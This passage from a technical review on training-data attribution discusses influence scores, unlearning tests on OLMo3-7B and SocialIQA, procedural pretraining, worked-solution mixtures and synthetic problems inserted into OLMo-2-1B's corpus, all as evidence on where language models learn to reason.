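The effect is large on DROP, where removing a quarter of the examples by influence made the model miss nine or ten more questions out of 50 than removing a quarter at random. It is smaller on RACE, and at 2,500 examples it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The advantage over TracIn is also modest, at two or three questions in most comparisons. Ruis and colleagues suggest the advantage is small because they fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, and curvature matters more the longer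 training goes on.

An influence score estimates the effect of one document, so the individual scores can miss effects of removing 2,000 at once. For example, removing every page that gives Everest's height would matter far more than removing one.

These results support likelihood as a proxy for accuracy only for short answers, because neither task asks for a written trace. Even the DROP questions that need subtraction test only the direct-answer measure. The fine-tuning data also differ from pretraining data. The removed examples made up as much as a quarter of the fine-tuning data and had the same form as the test questions. In pretraining, a web page about slopes is one of a vast number of documents, and the model may have seen it long before training ended.

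Existing methods would be enough to run this kind of test on reasoning traces. One could fine-tune the same model on 8,000 worked solutions and rank them once by their influence on the trace and once by their influence on the answer given the trace. One could then repeat the fine-tuning once without the top-ranked solutions from each list and compare the two models' accuracy. Kou and colleagues used influence scores to change a fine-tuning set of long traces, but they scored each completion as a whole, and the gains were small.

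### Unlearning pretraining documents

Unlearning is a substitute for retraining a model without a document, and it takes less compute. The researcher trains the finished model further to make it worse at predicting that document. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used unlearning in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* to check a ranking of pretraining documents for OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and a public corpus.

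They considered individual scores too noisy to interpret, so they first used a classifier to assign each document a topic, such as Literature, and a format, such as Q&A Forum. The 24 topics and 24 formats combine into 576 bins. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from every bin, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts. As in the Cohere study, they took document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the instruction-tuned one. A bin's score is the average over its documents and over all the questions in a benchmark, rescaled so that the 576 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

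The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. The study classes SocialIQA (questions about people's feelings and motives) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions) as reasoning, and the social-science and the science and mathematics (STEM) parts of MMLU as knowledge. For all four, the measurement function is the log-probability of the correct choice given the question. This is the direct-answer measure, so "reasoning" here refers to the type of question, not to anything the model writes.

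Under that measure, the benchmarks do not group by whether they test reasoning or knowledge. The bin scores for SocialIQA correlate at 0.22 with those for ARC-Challenge, the other reasoning benchmark, and at 0.06 and 0.09 with those for the two knowledge benchmarks. ARC-Challenge and the knowledge benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.53 or more. These three all draw on technical documentation, while SocialIQA draws on customer support and question-and-answer pages and on literature.

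One bin accounts for much of the difference between SocialIQA and the other benchmarks. Documents on literature in the customer-support format, mostly short exchanges about book clubs, score 16.0 for SocialIQA, -7.3 for MMLU social sciences and -5.8 for MMLU STEM. The project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives -1.9 for ARC-Challenge. The squares of 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so this bin alone accounts for 44 percent of the variance in the SocialIQA scores. I estimate from the published figures that the three correlations would be about 0.35 to 0.37 without it. SocialIQA would still differ from the other benchmarks, but by much less.

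The bin also holds only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that the researchers classified, so its total effect on the model is presumably small even if its average document has a high score. Its documents average 245 words, and TrackStar scales every gradient to length one, a step that gave short fragments too much weight in the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues. The bin's format may matter as much as its subject, since short questions and replies resemble SocialIQA items more than technical manuals do.

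For the unlearning test, Matlin and colleagues took the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark within one topic and trained the base model to forget them. Each step used the update

g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖

where g_retain is the loss gradient on a broad sample of other documents and g_forget the loss gradient on the 200. Following this update downhill keeps the loss low on ordinary text while raising it on the documents to forget, and dividing by the lengths stops either part from swamping the other. Training stopped once the model found the 200 documents as hard to predict as the original model found shuffled copies of them. As a control, they did the same with random documents on the same topic. With 24 topics and three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark.

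| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Extra loss from targeted documents (median, points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | -0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | -0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | -0.26 | -0.43 to -0.09 |

The ranking clearly beat random choice for one of the two reasoning benchmarks, SocialIQA, but not for the other, ARC-Challenge, where forgetting the targeted documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. The ranking made almost no difference for the two knowledge benchmarks.

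The paper describes the targeted set and the random control set as equal in size, but the study's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 200 targeted documents and 1,000 random ones. If the data page is right, the targeted set did more damage with fewer documents, but the two runs differed in both the number and the choice of documents.

Unlearning is also an easier test to pass than removal. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), an account by the institute that built the model, describes it as a test of whether the model would get worse if the researchers deleted the data. But unlearning a document does not produce the model that would have existed without it, because another document might have taught the same thing. A high score also means that the document's gradient points in much the same direction as the benchmark's,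 so unlearning the document should hurt performance on the benchmark almost by construction. The SocialIQA result therefore supports the ranking as a measure of what the finished model is sensitive to, but it is weaker evidence about where the model learned to reason about people.

### Adding algorithmic sequences

Addition tests avoid the problem of redundant documents, because the researcher controls what is new. They vary a good deal in what they add.

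*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural" for sequences that a simple algorithm generates, such as balanced brackets, a list followed by its sorted copy, or a series of stack operations followed by what is left on the stack. None of these sequences explains a method in words. The researchers compared a model trained first on these sequences and then on ordinary data with the same model trained only on the ordinary data.

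In the small-scale tests, the models had two layers and the second stage was an algorithmic task. Training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 percent at looking up a value in a list of 30 pairs. Other sequences helped with other tasks, including adding long numbers. Shuffling the tokens within the best sequences removed the benefit, so it came from their structure rather than the mix of symbols.

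They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 10.5 billion tokens. Procedural sequences amounting to 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the data were enough to beat standard pretraining on web text, code and informal mathematics. The models matched the baseline's loss with 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics.

Before the second stage, the researchers reset the model's token embeddings to random values, because the symbols in the sequences have no counterpart in ordinary text. Shared phrases and page layouts therefore cannot account for the gains, as they might for the Cohere correlations. But the saving was smallest for mathematics and largest for general web text, which suggests that the first stage helped learning in general rather than reasoning in particular. The experiment shows that training on rule-governed sequences helps a model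 learn, but it does not test whether pages that explain how to find a slope help the model write solutions.

### Adding worked solutions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, mixing FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with worked solutions from the MathLake dataset. The total stayed fixed, so more of one meant less of the other. They then measured the loss on the solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

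| Share of worked solutions | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Including a modest share of worked solutions in the training data helped, but training on them alone worked very badly because the model went through the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and overfitted. In a separate experiment with a fixed total of worked solutions, holding them back until later in training never helped.

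The outcome is the negative of the full-completion measure, averaged over tokens, so it has the same weakness as the Cohere scores. For a solution of 100 tokens, a fall in this outcome from 1.785 to 1.608 makes the text about 50 million times as likely, but its probability is still only about 10⁻⁷⁰, and the model may get no more answers right than before. Some of the gain could come from the model learning how worked solutions usually read. The experiment shows that worked solutions make other worked solutions more predictable, but not that they improve reasoning.

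Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that measures accuracy and separates facts from the method of combining them. They invented 32 people and 32 relations between them. Some training documents state single facts about who is related to whom, and others work through a chain of two to four relations to reach a final person. Every fact is stated on its own, but they left a fraction of the facts out of the worked chains. Each test question requires at least one of these held-out facts, so the model has to chain together facts that include one it has only seen stated on its own.

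In every setting shown, a mixture of both kinds of document gave better accuracy than either kind alone. This is good evidence that examples of a procedure can teach a model to apply it to facts absent from the examples. It also shows that a correct chain can depend both on documents that state the facts and on documents that demonstrate how to combine them.

For a simplified transformer with linear attention, they derived how the best mixture should change with the task. Let L be the number of steps in a chain and q the fraction of facts kept out of the worked chains, and let z = L(1 − q). As the number of facts grows, the best weight on single facts approaches

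β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

With half the facts held out, β is 0.50 for chains of two steps and 0.58 for chains of four. It always lies between one third and two thirds. Longer chains require more weight on single facts, which the researchers had not expected. The formula agrees with their results for an ordinary one-layer transformer, but it describes a toy model after a fixed amount of training, so the trend matters more than the exact values.

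### Inserting problems into a realistic corpus

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes the experiment most like real pretraining. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, replacing 0.09 percent of the data (about 180 million tokens) with synthetic school mathematics problems. They compared it with the original OLMo-2-1B at the same point in training, which had been trained the same way except for the inserted data.

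With a few examples in the prompt, the retrained model solved significantly more of these problems than the original. It also did somewhat better on problems that needed more steps than any it had seen in training, including an 11-step problem for which it wrote the shortest possible solution. Memorized answers cannot explain its success on these longer problems. A small amount of text demonstrating a procedure, mixed into an otherwise ordinary corpus, therefore improved this kind of reasoning.

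The test problems had the same form as the inserted ones, so the result does not show that the skill carries over to other mathematics. A correct answer also does not show that every step was sound. Puduppully and colleagues tested models on longer problems than those in training and found many correct answers with invalid traces.

To save compute, Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in the same training run, together changing 1.8 percent of the data. They tested whether the experiments affected one another and found the effects negligible. One experiment added documents about invented entities. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the new facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared in the data that followed. By the end, the model correctly answered 25 percent of the questions about them.

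The same model therefore has a reasoning skill and a set of facts whose sources are largely known, which is not true of the Cohere models. The improvement on the mathematics problems came from the inserted problems, and the invented facts can only have come from the inserted documents, so attribution methods can be tested on both. One could score the training data against the model's worked solutions, separately for the wording, the numbers and the final answer, and see which score ranks the inserted problems highest. For the Cohere models, the corresponding test would be to retrain them without the pages that explain slopes. Showing that such pages can improve reasoning is not enough to show that a particular solution came from them.
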